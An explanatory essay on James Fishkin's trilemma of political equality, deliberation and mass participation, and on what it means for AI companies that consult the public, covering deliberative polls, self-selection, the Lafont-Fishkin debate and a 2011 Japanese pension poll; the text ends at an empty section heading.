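# The trilemma of political equality, deliberation and mass participation in public input on AI

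## What is the trilemma, and why does it matter for deciding how AI should behave?

The trilemma of democratic reform is James Fishkin's argument that political equality, deliberation and mass participation conflict with one another. Fishkin, a political scientist at Stanford University, argues that familiar practices such as elections, public meetings and citizens' panels can secure any two of these democratic values, but only by sacrificing the third. He had governments in mind, but companies that build AI systems now face the same difficulty because several have begun to ask the public how those systems should behave.

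Suppose a developer wants to know what people think its chatbot should do when a user asks for medical advice, and can pay for 10,000 hours of their time. It could pay 500 people to spend a twenty-hour weekend reading about the subject, questioning experts and arguing with each other. Or it could pay 60,000 people to spend ten minutes each on a questionnaire. It could also pay nobody and open an online forum to anyone, but the people who care most about the subject would probably write most of the posts.

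*Let the Public Govern AI* (Siu, 2025) gives the usual reasons for consulting the public. A few people inside each company write the rules for what an AI system may do. They work out of public view, and their rules affect millions. Outsiders raise questions that internal teams miss, and companies hope to gain users' trust. Siu writes as an advocate, since she is associate director of Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which runs consultations with these companies. She reports that two forums held by Meta and the lab brought together 1,500 people from six countries to discuss chatbots and AI agents. Anthropic worked with the Collective Intelligence Project to gather 1,000 people, who drafted principles for its AI.

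Those numbers are tiny beside the millions of people whom the rules affect. If 1,000 of a chatbot's billion users deliberated, each would stand for a million. Even so, the precision of a random sample depends mainly on its own size and hardly at all on the size of the population, as Fishkin (2019) points out in *Democracy When the People Are Thinking*. A simple random sample of 1,000 has a margin of error of about three percentage points whether it comes from one city or from a billion users. But the larger the population, the more people have had no part in the result.

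### The three values

Political equality means that each person's views count the same. In *Making Deliberative Democracy Practical* (2011), Fishkin proposes testing whether a procedure gives everyone a theoretically equal chance of casting the deciding vote. US Senate elections fail this test because a vote in Rhode Island carries far more weight than a vote in New York. Random selection offers another way to pass, because everyone has an equal chance of being selected and the opinions of those selected then count equally.

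Deliberation means weighing an issue with good information and exchanging reasons about it with people who disagree. Fishkin requires "shared discussion" under good conditions, with balanced arguments and conscientious participants. Someone who reads a leaflet alone is not deliberating in this sense, and neither is a group of friends who already agree.

In the same article, participation covers anything ordinary citizens do to influence policy or the public debate about it, from voting to speaking at a meeting. Fishkin calls participation "mass" only when most of the population takes part, so a few people acting on everyone's behalf do not meet the standard. In a national vote, that population is the electorate. A chatbot has no electorate, so its developer must first decide whether to count its users, the citizens of one country or everyone the system might affect.

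A familiar practice secures each pair of values:

| Practice | Secures | Gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberative poll (a random sample meets to discuss an issue) | Political equality and deliberation | Mass participation |
| National vote | Political equality and mass participation | Deliberation |
| Open public meeting | Deliberation and mass participation | Political equality |

The last row fits least well. Anyone can attend an open meeting, but a hall holds a few hundred people and most of the town stays at home. Online forums come closer to mass participation, and *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) uses them as its example of this pair. Fishkin attributes much of the conflict to rational ignorance, meaning that people do not study an issue when one vote or voice among millions will hardly change the result.

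### Minipublics, open calls and Polis

A minipublic is a small group of citizens, usually chosen by lot, who meet to deliberate on an issue. According to Fishkin and Mansbridge (2017), in *Introduction*, citizens' juries have a couple of dozen members, while deliberative polls have hundreds. A minipublic's conclusions should show what the whole population would think given the same opportunity to deliberate, but only if the sample resembles the population and deliberates under good conditions.

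The deliberative poll is Fishkin's own kind of minipublic. Participedia, an online reference on public participation, traces it to an article he published in the *Atlantic Monthly* in August 1988. Organisers survey a random sample of the population and then invite the respondents to deliberate, typically for a weekend. An advisory committee whose members hold opposing views vets the briefing materials. Participants talk in small groups, of about fifteen people in the 2011 account, with moderators who stop anyone from dominating. The groups agree on questions and put them to experts with competing views in a plenary session. At the end, everyone answers the original questionnaire again, confidentially. Many deliberative polls also survey a control group that does not deliberate, so that organisers can distinguish the effect of the discussions from a general shift in opinion.

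Since 2017, Mongolian law has required parliament to convene a deliberative poll before it can consider a constitutional amendment. In the first one, Fishkin reports, nearly 700 citizens considered 18 proposals over a long weekend. Support for adding a second chamber of parliament fell from 61 percent before deliberation, the only figure an ordinary opinion poll would have captured, to 30 percent afterward.

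This design uses a confidential questionnaire, unlike juries and citizens' assemblies, which work towards an agreed verdict or statement. Fishkin avoids seeking consensus because research on juries found that pressure to agree distorts the outcome. Groups that start on one side of an issue also tend to move further towards that side.

Self-selection, the alternative to choosing by lot, lets people decide for themselves whether to join, so the group may differ from the population. Fishkin's example is the "Citizen's Briefing Book", an online consultation that Barack Obama's team ran during the presidential transition. While the country was fighting two wars in the middle of an economic crisis, the self-selected participants in such consultations gave top priority to legalising marijuana and online gambling. Organised groups can also flood an open call with supporters, but they cannot do this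 to a random sample because nobody can volunteer for one.

Polis is an online tool that combines features of a poll and a forum. Participants write short statements and vote on each other's, and the software groups people by how they vote. Large numbers can take part at little cost, but they respond to one another by voting rather than in conversation. Organisers can open a consultation to anyone or invite a chosen sample, so how well Polis serves political equality depends largely on how they recruit participants.

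Newer designs use AI to bring back some of the discussion. An AI mediator, such as Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, drafts statements of common ground from participants' written views. An automated moderator manages speaking turns, time and the agenda in a live group discussion. Fishkin's colleagues at Stanford have built one for video meetings.

### How Fishkin's argument changed

In his 1991 book *Democracy and Deliberation*, Fishkin was mainly worried about two values, political equality and deliberation. Fishkin and Luskin (2005) cite the book for the claim that America's long movement towards political equality unintentionally reduced deliberation. Primaries, referendums and the direct election of senators gave ordinary citizens more say, but little reason to inform themselves. Fishkin's 1991 remedy was a national jury for each party, in which randomly selected party members would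 question the presidential candidates at length early in the primary season and then vote for a favourite.

The third value at this stage seems to have been non-tyranny. A blog post, *Deliberative Democracy* (2011), summarises a text by Fishkin and draws a triangle with deliberation, political equality and non-tyranny at its corners. The post dates the text to 1991, but this is a second-hand account and the date may be wrong. In the 2011 article, Fishkin defines non-tyranny as avoiding any policy that imposes severe deprivations when an alternative would have imposed them on nobody. He notes that non-tyranny concerns the effects of a decision, while the other values concern the design of democratic institutions. It is therefore an odd value to group with them, since a perfectly equal and thoughtful vote can still severely harm a minority.

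An early objection to Fishkin's proposal concerned mass participation. In *Book Review*, the law professor Michael Fitts (1993) found the party jury in Fishkin's 1991 book ingenious but disquieting. He warned that meaningful participation for a representative sample alone could worsen the decline in public participation, and argued that healthy institutions must help the mass of citizens take part and talk.

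By 2000 Fishkin had described the problem as a choice between two kinds of public opinion. Referendums and ordinary polls record what people actually think, usually with little information and even less attention. Deliberative bodies show what people would think under better conditions, but hardly anyone who didn't take part holds that opinion. The only way to avoid the choice would be for the entire public to share an informed opinion, which Fishkin (2000), in *Virtual Democratic Possibilities*, called "a nearly utopian possibility under most conditions".

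By 2009 the argument had its present name. Fishkin (2009), in *When the people speak*, titled the second chapter "The trilemma of democratic reform" and set participation beside equality and deliberation. Non-tyranny stayed in the wider theory. The 2011 article sorts democratic theories by which two of four principles they firmly embrace:

- Competitive democracy, the familiar system of contested elections, embraces political equality and non-tyranny.
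- Elite deliberation, as in James Madison's plan for the Senate, embraces deliberation and non-tyranny.
- Participatory democracy embraces political equality and participation.
- Deliberative democracy embraces political equality and deliberation.

No theory on this list is built on participation and deliberation, the two principles associated with the open meeting. Fishkin wrote that theories that aim at more than two principles turn out to be "utopian or vacuous". But in the same article he accepts that getting everyone to deliberate, if it were possible, would serve deliberative democracy as well as a random sample does, and he mentions a plan for doing so, which he describes as ambitious and elaborate.

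That plan is Deliberation Day, which Fishkin and the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman published in 2004. On a national holiday, the state would pay citizens to meet near their homes in gatherings of about 500, divided into groups of about a dozen, on the model of a deliberative poll. Critics thought the cost made it utopian. In his 2018 book *Democracy When the People Are Thinking*, Fishkin made it the capstone of a proposal for securing all three values, and he has since argued that online meetings with automated moderators would cut the cost. He still maintains that existing practices force a choice among the three, but he never claimed to prove that combining them is impossible, and since 2018 he has treated the trilemma as a challenge that new institutions could overcome.

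Fishkin's 2025 book, *Can Deliberation Cure the Ills of Democracy?*, appears to keep this position. In Salon's *Deliberative democracy* (2025), he explained the question mark in the title by saying that spreading deliberation needs no constitutional change, only collective political will. He told the interview series The Creative Process that scaling is the hardest part but that nothing rules it out, and that deliberative polls would do a great deal of good even if deliberation never scaled.

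Fishkin now emphasizes many separate uses of deliberation rather than one great national holiday. He describes using it in schools, before elections and in drafting ballot measures, with each use worthwhile by itself. He says the software, which was still in trials a few years earlier, has run in about 60 countries. This is progress on cost but not yet mass participation, since the number of participants in each country may be small. Fishkin himself spoke to Salon of reaching very large numbers "eventually".

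### Two meanings of "inclusion"

Writers use different terms for mass participation when they restate the trilemma. *Agora* (2026), a paper on teaching people to find consensus with the help of AI, keeps "mass participation". *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* replaces it with "inclusion", meaning that as many people as possible exercise their voice or their right to vote. But "inclusion" can also mean that everyone has an equal chance of being chosen, and Fishkin has said that one could call a well-drawn minipublic inclusive in that sense. Salon lists four criteria from his 2025 book for a government that reflects the will of the people. The first is "inclusion on an equal basis", which a random sample can meet.

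Whether there is a trilemma depends on what "inclusion" means. If it means an equal chance of selection, a deliberative poll of 500 people has equality, deliberation and inclusion together, so there is no conflict. If it means taking part, the same poll leaves out nearly everyone. A company could truthfully call its consultation inclusive in the first sense even if almost none of its users had heard of it. The two ideas therefore need separate names. An equal chance of selection is a form of political equality, and mass participation is active involvement by most of the affected population.

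"Deliberation" can also be defined loosely. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* describes it as citizens thoughtfully considering issues, which a person can do alone, while Fishkin's definition requires discussion with others. If thousands of people each write a careful opinion for a machine to summarise, they have deliberated in the looser sense, but not in Fishkin's unless the process also gets them to respond to each other's reasons.

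## Why should gaining two of the three values cost the third?

The trilemma consists of three arguments, one for each pair of values. Each depends on its own premise about cost, motive or attendance, so a new technology or policy might refute one argument without affecting the others.

### Equality and deliberation: almost nobody gets a seat

Deliberation takes hours of every participant's time, and organisers must pay for moderators, briefing materials and experts. They can usually afford it only for a small group. If they also want everyone's views to count equally, they choose the group by lot. This gives everyone the same chance of a seat, but almost everyone is left out. The argument assumes that a country cannot afford to have all its citizens deliberate. If it could, it would not need to draw lots.

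A larger population makes this loss worse, even though the sample stays about as accurate. When opinion on a yes-or-no question splits evenly, the margin of error of a simple random sample of *n* people, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, is about 1.96 × √(0.25 ÷ *n*), or 4.4 percentage points for 500 people. In a country of 250 million adults, a sample of that size gives each adult a 1 in 500,000 chance of a seat. In a town of 5,000 adults, the chance is 1 in 10, while the margin is only slightly smaller, at 4.2 points.

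The ancient Athenians reduced the loss by taking turns. They filled their Council of 500 by lot, and Fishkin cites the historian Mogens Herman Hansen's estimate that about one citizen in three served on it at some point. But Athens had only 30,000 to 60,000 citizens with political rights, all of them men. A country with 250 million adults would have to convene about 8,300 panels of 500 people every year, or 23 a day, to give each adult one turn in sixty years.

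Even if a sample reports the public's considered views accurately, the people outside it can miss other benefits of taking part. The political scientist Sidney Verba writes in *Fairness, Equality, and Democracy* (2006) that, as well as conveying preferences, participation teaches people about politics, gives them a sense of belonging to the same community and builds support for the political system. With a sample of 500, only 500 people get the learning and the sense of belonging. Whether everyone else should accept the sample's conclusions is a separate dispute.

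### Equality and participation: rational ignorance

A national vote lets everyone take part and counts each vote once, but it gives voters little reason to study the issue. The economist Anthony Downs set out the problem in *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957).

Suppose the better of two policies would be worth $10,000 to a voter, and she has no idea how other people will vote, so she treats every possible count as equally likely. Her vote changes the result only if the others tie. With 500 other voters, the better policy can get anywhere from 0 to 500 of their votes, so the chance of a tie is 1 in 501. Voting for the better policy is worth about $20 to her on average, which might make an hour of reading worthwhile. With 250 million other voters, the chance is about 1 in 250 million and the average gain is 0.004 cents.

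The calculation assumes that she considers only her own gain. If she also cares about everyone else's $10,000, the stake grows with the population and cancels out the falling chance of a tie. Some people also follow politics from duty or enjoyment. Downs's argument therefore allows for some informed voters. It assumes that most people's public spirit or curiosity is too weak to make up for the missing private reward, which is a claim about how people behave. Fishkin cites a large body of research that finds the public poorly informed in almost every country. He adds that people who pay attention tend to follow the side they already favor. So even a well-informed voter may never have had to answer anyone who disagreed with her.

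### Deliberation and participation: the wrong mix of people

Organisers could instead invite everyone to a long and serious discussion. Most people have little reason to give up the time, just as they have little reason to study before a vote. Those who come will tend to care unusually strongly about the issue or find it unusually easy to attend. This self-selection produces participatory distortion, the gap between the views of those who take part and the views of the whole population.

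A small difference in enthusiasm can greatly distort the result. Suppose 10 percent of a city of a million people support a proposal and 90 percent oppose it. If one supporter in ten comes to the meetings but only one opponent in a hundred does, 10,000 supporters and 9,000 opponents attend. The proposal then has 53 percent support at the meetings, 43 points more than in the city as a whole. A random sample of the same size would have a margin of error of 0.7 points. Recruiting more people does not help unless it also brings the two attendance rates closer together. If both rates doubled, 38,000 people would come and the proposal would still have 53 percent support.

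Verba explains that attendance rates differ even when everyone has the same right to attend, because people need the skills to speak and organise, time, sometimes money, and a belief that their effort will matter. Schools, jobs and past experience supply these unequally. In his research, many people stayed out of politics because they had tried and failed. He finds voting the most equal form of political activity in the United States and financial contributions the least equal. Even protest is more common among the advantaged, though it is supposed to be the weapon of the weak.

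He does not regard every absence as unfair. Someone who skips a council meeting to watch television has made a choice, unlike someone who cannot pay a babysitter. But both absences have the same effect on an attempt to learn what the public thinks, because neither person gives their views at the meeting.

### The limits on speaking and listening

Even if everyone wanted to come, a single meeting could not give them all a turn to speak. If 1,000 people each speak for five minutes in one room, the meeting lasts more than 83 hours. If they divide into groups of ten that meet at the same time, everyone has spoken after 50 minutes, but each person has heard only nine others.

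| Five minutes of speech each | Time for 1,000 people | Time for 250 million people | Others each person hears |
|---|---|---|---|
| One room | 83 hours | About 2,400 years | Everyone |
| Parallel groups of ten | 50 minutes | 50 minutes | Nine |

With parallel groups, a country could let any number of people speak without lengthening the meeting. The limit on listening remains, because nobody can follow two conversations at once. Reshuffling the groups of ten until each of the 1,000 people had heard all the others would take at least 111 rounds, or more than 92 hours, which is longer than the meeting in one room. Reading is faster than listening, but the time it takes still grows in proportion to the number of contributions. At three minutes each, 1,000 contributions would take 50 hours to read.

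People can still influence others whom they never hear directly if each group passes something on. *Towards large-scale deliberative decision-making* (Goel and Lee, 2016) studies a mathematical version of this idea. In the simplest case, opinions lie along a line from left to right, and everyone prefers opinions closer to their own. Each participant starts with one token. Three people meet, and each votes for one of the other two. The person in the middle gets two votes, because the people on either side both prefer the middle to the opposite end. That person's opinion then receives the group's tokens, which give it more weight in later rounds. The process repeats until one opinion has all the tokens.

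Goel and Lee proved that the winning opinion comes very close to the median of the whole group, and that each person needs few meetings on average. That average grows no faster than the square of the logarithm of the group's size, so the bound for a million participants is four times the bound for 1,000. They also proved that no sequence of two-person meetings can achieve both results if it satisfies certain natural conditions. In a group of three, two people can outvote one who has an extreme view, but a pair has no such protection.

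This is encouraging about scale, but it doesn't remove the limit on listening. Opinions in the model never change, so the process finds the median of the opinions people started with, which a ballot could also find in this simple case. As Goel and Lee acknowledge, deliberation involves a reasoned exchange of information. If that exchange changed people's minds, the opinion worth finding would be the median after deliberation. A small group can pass on its choice with a token, but other people need time and attention to take in its reasons.

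### How many people would deliberate if someone asked them?

The arguments about ignorance and self-selection both assume that most people will not put in the effort. John Hibbing and Elizabeth Theiss-Morse, who are critics of deliberation, went further in *Stealth Democracy* (2002), arguing that most Americans dislike politics and get involved only to keep corrupt politicians in check. Another critic, the judge and legal scholar Richard Posner, remarked that if a day of political discussion were worthwhile, nobody would have to pay voters to attend.

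Neblo, Esterling and colleagues (2010), in *Who Wants To Deliberate—And Why?*, objected that existing habits show who deliberates now, not who would accept a better invitation. In 2006 they asked a national sample of Americans how interested they would be in a hypothetical session, randomly varying whether it lasted an hour or a day, whether it took place online or in person, whether an official attended, and whether participants were paid $25. Of those asked, 83 percent were at least somewhat interested, including 27 percent who were extremely interested. The payment and the presence of a member of Congress raised interest slightly. The session's length made no detectable difference, which suggests that some people had not seriously imagined giving up a day.

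They then tested real behaviour by working with members of Congress to invite random samples of constituents to discuss immigration policy online with their own representative for an hour. Participants also had to read background material and complete four surveys. Of those who received the invitation, 65 percent agreed in principle. The researchers randomly assigned some of these people to a session, and 34 percent of those assigned attended. Multiplying the two rates suggests that about 22 percent of invitees would have come if everyone who agreed had been given a place.

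That figure is too low for mass participation as Fishkin defines it, since most people would still be absent, but it is far higher than the critics' account would suggest. The same share of 250 million adults would be 55 million people. That estimate is probably too high, because the people invited already belonged to a survey panel and had the chance to question a member of Congress. An AI company inviting its users to a weekend of discussion could not count on either advantage.

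The findings on who was willing to take part challenge the trilemma more strongly. Younger people, members of racial minorities and people with lower incomes expressed more interest in the hypothetical session, the reverse of the usual pattern in American politics. On many measures, the people who attended the real sessions were also more representative than voters. Neblo and colleagues concluded that deliberation attracts people who are put off by ordinary partisan politics. Among the minority who did not want to deliberate, 42 percent said they did not know enough, 31 percent that they were too busy, 29 percent that they disliked conflict and only 15 percent that they had no interest in politics.

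Self-selection still had some effect. People with jobs were less willing to attend, and among those who had agreed, white people were somewhat more likely to turn up. Open hearings often attract the same advantaged groups as elections do, and Neblo and colleagues suggest that inviting a broad random sample may have reversed this pattern. If so, their experiment shows that organisers can reduce participatory distortion by seeking people out, but it provides little evidence that an open call would do the same.

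The random sample also has a weakness. The lottery gives everyone an equal chance of an invitation, but the people invited decide for themselves whether to come. At an acceptance rate of 22 percent, organisers would have to invite about 2,260 people to fill 500 seats. They can check how far this skews the sample by comparing those who attend with those who decline. Luskin and Fishkin reported 114 such comparisons for one American deliberative poll, the National Issues Convention. These comparisons can detect differences only in the characteristics that the survey measured.

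### Does disagreement keep people out of politics?

In his argument about open meetings, Fishkin assumes that deliberation and participation can go together if organisers give up equality. The political scientist Diana Mutz has questioned even that, arguing that people who hear opposing views, as deliberation requires, tend to be less politically active.

*The Consequences of Cross-Cutting Networks for Political Participation* (Mutz, 2002) relies mainly on a telephone survey conducted before the 1996 presidential election. Interviewers asked 780 Americans about up to three people they discussed politics with and how far they agreed with each one. People who disagreed more with their discussion partners were less likely to say they would vote. A separate 1992 survey gave similar results for voting and for activities such as donating to a candidate. In that survey, people who faced more disagreement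 also made up their minds later in the campaign.

Mutz considered two explanations for the link between disagreement and not voting. Hearing both sides might leave people unsure what they think, or they might stay out of politics to avoid upsetting friends and colleagues. The evidence favoured the second explanation, since the link was concentrated among people who disliked conflict. In her 2006 book, *Hearing the Other Side*, she developed these findings into a broader argument that deliberative and participatory democracy are in tension.

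Such a survey cannot establish the direction of cause, because activists may choose friends who agree with them. Shi (2015), in *Cross-cutting Messages and Voter Turnout*, avoided that problem by sending postcards to randomly chosen Democrats and Republicans in North Carolina before a vote on a constitutional amendment about same-sex marriage. The postcards summarised either liberal or conservative opinions, and reading the opposing side's opinions made people less likely to vote. Random assignment makes this experiment better evidence of cause than the survey, but a postcard differs greatly from a moderated discussion, in which people can reply.

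Mutz has since revised her account. *The persistence of cross-cutting discussion in a politicized public sphere* (Mutz, 2025) reports the results of her 2020 repeat of the 1996 survey. Americans discussed politics with an average of 2.01 people, up from 1.66 in 1996. Nearly all the growth came from like-minded contacts, while the number of opponents hardly changed. Political participation was higher than in 1996, and tolerance of disliked groups was lower.

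When Mutz counted like-minded and opposing contacts separately, the number of like-minded contacts predicted voting and other activity, but the number of opposing contacts did not clearly predict either. She still sees a tension between participation and tolerance, but this later analysis makes it less threatening to deliberation. If contact with allies encourages people to participate and contact with opponents doesn't discourage them, adding a discussion with opponents need not reduce participation. She did not test causes this time, so the new interpretation is plausible but unproven.

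If social discomfort is the main deterrent, organised deliberation may also put people off less than everyday arguments do, because participants in a moderated session with strangers do not risk a friendship. Neblo and colleagues found no sign that their sessions discouraged participation. Sixty percent of the people who had described themselves as avoiding conflict were willing to attend, and 96 percent of participants said they would like to do something similar on other issues. Dislike of conflict lowered willingness by only about five or six percentage points.

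One proposed answer to the tension is to have some citizens deliberate while committed partisans campaign and organise. Mutz, in *Reflections On Hearing The Other Side, In Theory And In Practice*, finds it hard to see how the benefits of hearing opponents would reach the partisans. Minipublics face the same difficulty, since members who learn a great deal in a weekend then return to a public that has not learned it.

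### A regularity, not an impossibility

Fishkin claims that commitment to any two of the values will "routinely" undermine the third, which is a claim about what usually happens under familiar practices. Goel and Lee's theorem about pairs is an impossibility result, showing that no procedure that meets their stated conditions can come close to the group's median. The trilemma has no comparable result, because the three values do not conflict by definition. If a village has twelve adults, all twelve can meet, argue over an issue with good information and cast one vote each, which gives the village political equality, deliberation and mass participation.

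The conflict therefore comes from the size of the population and the time people must give up to take part. Fishkin also accepts that there may be exceptions in large countries, and discusses Bruce Ackerman's theory of "constitutional moments", rare periods such as the American founding and the civil rights era when much of the public engages deeply with basic questions. These periods do not refute the claim that the three values routinely conflict, but they count against any claim that people are incapable of mass deliberation.

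The three arguments are not equally well supported. The argument about random samples can be challenged only on cost, because a small group must leave out most of a large population. Rational ignorance is a strong tendency, but it depends on motives that vary from person to person. The argument about open participation has the weakest general support. Self-selection usually distorts a group, but the experiment with members of Congress suggests that the size and even the direction of the distortion depend on the invitation.

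The word "familiar" could also make the trilemma untestable, because its defenders could call every successful design unfamiliar. The claim is useful only if it explains which obstacle a new design has to overcome, so that observers can check whether the design has overcome it.

### What payment, compulsion and cheaper discussion would change

Payment weakens the premise that people lack a private reason to take part. By covering lost wages or a babysitter, it can also reduce self-selection. But payment for attendance gives people no extra reason to think about the issues, and it may change who comes without making the group representative. Athens introduced payments when participation fell, and Fishkin notes that critics then complained that the poor and the elderly dominated the juries. The $25 that Neblo and colleagues offered raised average interest by only about an eighth of a point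 on a five-point scale. Paying that sum to 250 million adults would cost $6.25 billion, not including moderators.

Compulsory participation would directly counter self-selection. Verba points out that equal participation would require a legal minimum and a legal maximum for each person. Voting already has a maximum of one ballot, and some countries set a minimum by making it compulsory. He thinks compulsory attendance at meetings would seem authoritarian, and he finds a limit on letters to officials hard to imagine. Mutz suggests that mandatory voting might ease the tension she describes, because voluntary politics relies on anger and enthusiasm to get people to take part. But neither compulsory voting nor compulsory attendance would make anyone read the briefing materials, and an AI developer has no authority to compel the public to participate.

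If software can replace paid moderators and video calls can replace travel, organisers can afford many more seats, which weakens the case for keeping the random sample small. The cheapest option is to drop the discussion and ask people to reflect alone. *Testing the Benefits of Public Deliberation* (Minozzi, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) notes that some theorists recommend this, although there has been little evidence either way on what public discussion adds. Reflecting alone would also remove the exchange of reasons that Fishkin's definition requires. The main burden of that exchange is the time it takes participants. A twenty-hour weekend for 250 million adults would take five billion hours, however little the organisers spent.

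## Can a small sample decide for the people it leaves out?

If most people will never deliberate on an issue, a sample has to do it for them. Fishkin defends this by treating the sample's final views as a prediction of what everyone else would think if they deliberated too. The philosopher Cristina Lafont thinks that even if the prediction is right, people who weren't invited have no good reason to accept a conclusion they disagree with. She and Fishkin have argued about this in print.

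### Lafont's objection

Lafont (2017), in *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?*, starts from the idea that citizens govern themselves only if they can endorse the laws as their own. People who want to impose a law therefore owe reasons to everyone who will have to obey it. She then asks what could justify giving a minipublic the power to make binding decisions without an election or referendum to confirm them.

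One possible justification for letting a small sample decide is that its members have studied the issue and will decide better than the public would. Lafont replies that, in that case, they don't need to resemble the public. Experts might decide better still, and so might a panel that included foreigners or left out anyone likely to be biased, as courts do when they select jurors. The argument also counts against elections, because if uninformed opinion deserves no hearing, it is hard to explain why uninformed people should vote.

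Defenders of minipublics can argue that the members are ordinary citizens, so any other citizen can trust them to decide as she would have. Lafont accepts that people chosen by lottery are less likely than politicians to have hidden agendas. But a sample that resembles the public as a whole cannot resemble every member of it. If the country is divided, some members of the sample will share a given citizen's values and others will oppose them, so she cannot assume that her side will win.

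Deliberation then weakens even the sample's overall resemblance to the public. The sample's opinions match the public's before the weekend but may differ sharply afterwards, and organisers hold the event because they expect opinions to change. Fishkin has written that a deliberative poll "leaves the rest of the population largely untouched", and Lafont answers that this is the problem. In her view, participants who claim to speak for the people after deliberating are usurping the people's voice.

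### When is deference blind?

Such a minipublic would demand what Lafont calls "blind deference" from everyone else. In *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts*, a reply to critics of her 2019 book *Democracy without Shortcuts*, Lafont (2020) writes that people defer blindly when they have no reason to expect a decision to match the one they would have made themselves with the relevant information. Her example is a voter who picks a candidate by tossing a coin.

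Someone who defers to a panel does so blindly, in Lafont's sense, if its answer could go against everything she values. This is true even if she defers freely and thinks the panel is likely to find the correct answer. Ignorance alone does not make deference blind, since someone who knows nothing about water regulation can sensibly follow an environmental group whose values she shares.

Lafont adds that citizens have no more reason to think that the majority of a minipublic shares their values than that the minority does. This seems too strong. If 65 percent of a well-drawn sample supports a proposal after deliberating, about 65 percent of the people outside it would probably have supported it too if they had deliberated. An outsider who knows nothing else about her own likely view therefore has a 65 percent chance of agreeing with the majority. The political theorist Robert Goodin made a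 related point, citing a proof that under certain conditions majority rule gives people their own way as often as possible. Lafont accepts that someone who defers for that reason is not deferring blindly.

Her concession helps some people more than others. Members of a small religious group can often predict that they would end up on the losing side of a question about euthanasia, so they can infer little about themselves from the 65 percent figure. The objection is strongest when lasting differences in values decide the answer, and much weaker when most people want the same thing and disagree only about how to get it.

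### Fishkin's replies

Fishkin answers that nobody has to follow a sample blindly, because organisers can publish the reasons that changed its members' minds. He draws on John Stuart Mill's idea of a parliament where every citizen can find someone who argues for her opinion as well as she could. She hears opponents respond, and if her side loses, she can see that the majority considered the other side's reasons better.

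Lafont had anticipated this reply. If a citizen finds the published reasons convincing, she is trusting her own judgment and no longer needs to trust the sample. If she finds them unconvincing, she has learned that the majority of the sample is not like her. Publishing the reasons improves public debate, but it does not give the sample authority over someone who has read them and still disagrees.

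Fishkin also argues that governments cannot wait for everyone to become informed. They usually have to choose between an ordinary poll and a deliberative one, and both leave out nearly everyone. He compares the two polls to a jury's votes before and after a trial, where nobody would want the judge to follow the earlier vote.

The comparison works well as an argument about the quality of a decision but is less helpful on the authority to make it, since courts do not require a jury to mirror the public's opinions and they remove people who seem biased. Lafont could accept everything Fishkin says about the two votes and still ask why the group that decides should be a cross-section of the public.

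Her own solution is to change public opinion itself, which she illustrates with a case from the philosopher Philip Pettit. He imagines a country where mild criminal sentences work well, until an offender who was spared prison commits a horrific crime and politicians win votes by demanding harsher punishment. Pettit would have sentencing overseen by a commission that includes experts and a cross-section of the public. Lafont thinks a public that has already settled the question is better protection. She doubts that any amount of manipulation could bring back the death penalty in Europe, because an overwhelming majority rejects it. That may be true, but public opinion can take decades to settle, and the politicians in Pettit's example face an election much sooner.

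Fishkin and Lafont also disagree about what counts as second best. Fishkin calls the deliberative poll a second best because it lacks mass participation. His first choice is Deliberation Day, when nearly everyone would deliberate. Lafont says she would gladly accept a second best that came closer to the same goal, but if that goal is self-government, she thinks letting a few people decide while the rest follow takes a country further from it.

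### The Japanese pension poll

Fishkin illustrates the stakes with a deliberative poll held in Tokyo in May 2011. He says Japan's government was considering a privatised pension system in which each worker would invest in a personal fund, roughly as in Chile. Support among participants fell from 69 to 29 percent once they understood that they would bear the investment risk themselves. He adds that the government eventually followed the same logic as the participants.

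The organisers described the question differently in their briefing booklet, *年金をどうする* ("What should we do about pensions?", Keio University's DP Research Center, 2011). They told participants that they were not there to judge a government proposal, and noted that privatisation rarely came up in public debate. The choice was how to finance the part of the public pension that depends on earnings. Under a pay-as-you-go system, today's workers pay for today's pensioners, while under a funded system, each generation saves for its own retirement.

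The results come from the organisers' report, Keio University's DP Research Center, *年金をどうする* (2012):

| Preferred system | First survey | On arrival | After deliberation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funded | 69% | 63% | 35% |
| In between | 18% | 19% | 32% |
| Pay-as-you-go | 11% | 16% | 32% |

Fishkin gives 29 percent where the organisers give 35 percent, and the source of his figure is unclear. The fall is very large with either figure, which supports his main point. A government that followed the first survey would have acted on a majority that disappeared after one weekend of discussion.

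But no new majority replaced it. The participants ended up split into three nearly equal groups, and with only 127 people the margin of error is about nine points. Fishkin's choice between an uninformed majority and an informed one did not arise on this question, but it did on taxes, where support for raising the consumption tax to pay for social security grew from 64 to 75 percent.

Lafont can also use these results. About half as many participants favoured a funded system at the end as at the start, and those who still did had heard the same experts as everyone else. So someone who favoured it in February could not tell from the totals whether she would have changed her mind by May if she had taken part.

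The poll also tests Fishkin's claim that the reasons for a change will be clear to outsiders. He attributes the change to investment risk. The Keio researchers attribute it to the cost of switching systems, because workers would have to pay for current pensioners and their own retirement at once. Five of the ten questions the small groups asked the experts on this topic were about the burden or process of the transition. The briefing booklet did list poor investment returns as a drawback of funded pensions, so both reasons may have contributed. Still, an outsider who relied on Fishkin's account would weigh a different argument and proposal from those the Keio researchers describe.

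Participants received the booklet before they arrived, but support for a funded system had fallen by only six points since the first survey. It fell by another 28 points during the weekend. This suggests that discussion and questions to experts changed minds far more than reading did. If so, published reasons may have little effect on people who did not attend, because reading them is more like reading the booklet than joining the discussion. One small poll cannot establish this, and some participants may not have read the booklet carefully.

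The sample also had weaknesses. *Can Deliberative Polls Solve the Problems of Inter-temporal Conflict?* (Sone, 2013) reports that the organisers drew 3,000 voters, of whom 2,143 answered the first survey and 127 attended. Turnout was lower than planned after the earthquake that March. Just over half of the participants were in their fifties or sixties, a larger share than in the first survey, which is a problem when the topic is how much one generation should pay for another. On arrival, younger participants favoured a funded system more than older ones did, but this difference had mostly disappeared by the end.

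The poll's influence on the government is also uncertain. Japan's main parties agreed in June 2012 to reform tax and social security, beginning with a higher consumption tax, according to the research institute NIRA. That fits the participants' views, but the booklet shows that politicians were already discussing such an increase before the participants met. The poll was an academic project paid for by a research grant, so no one was obliged to follow its conclusions.

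### How many people take part in a lawsuit?

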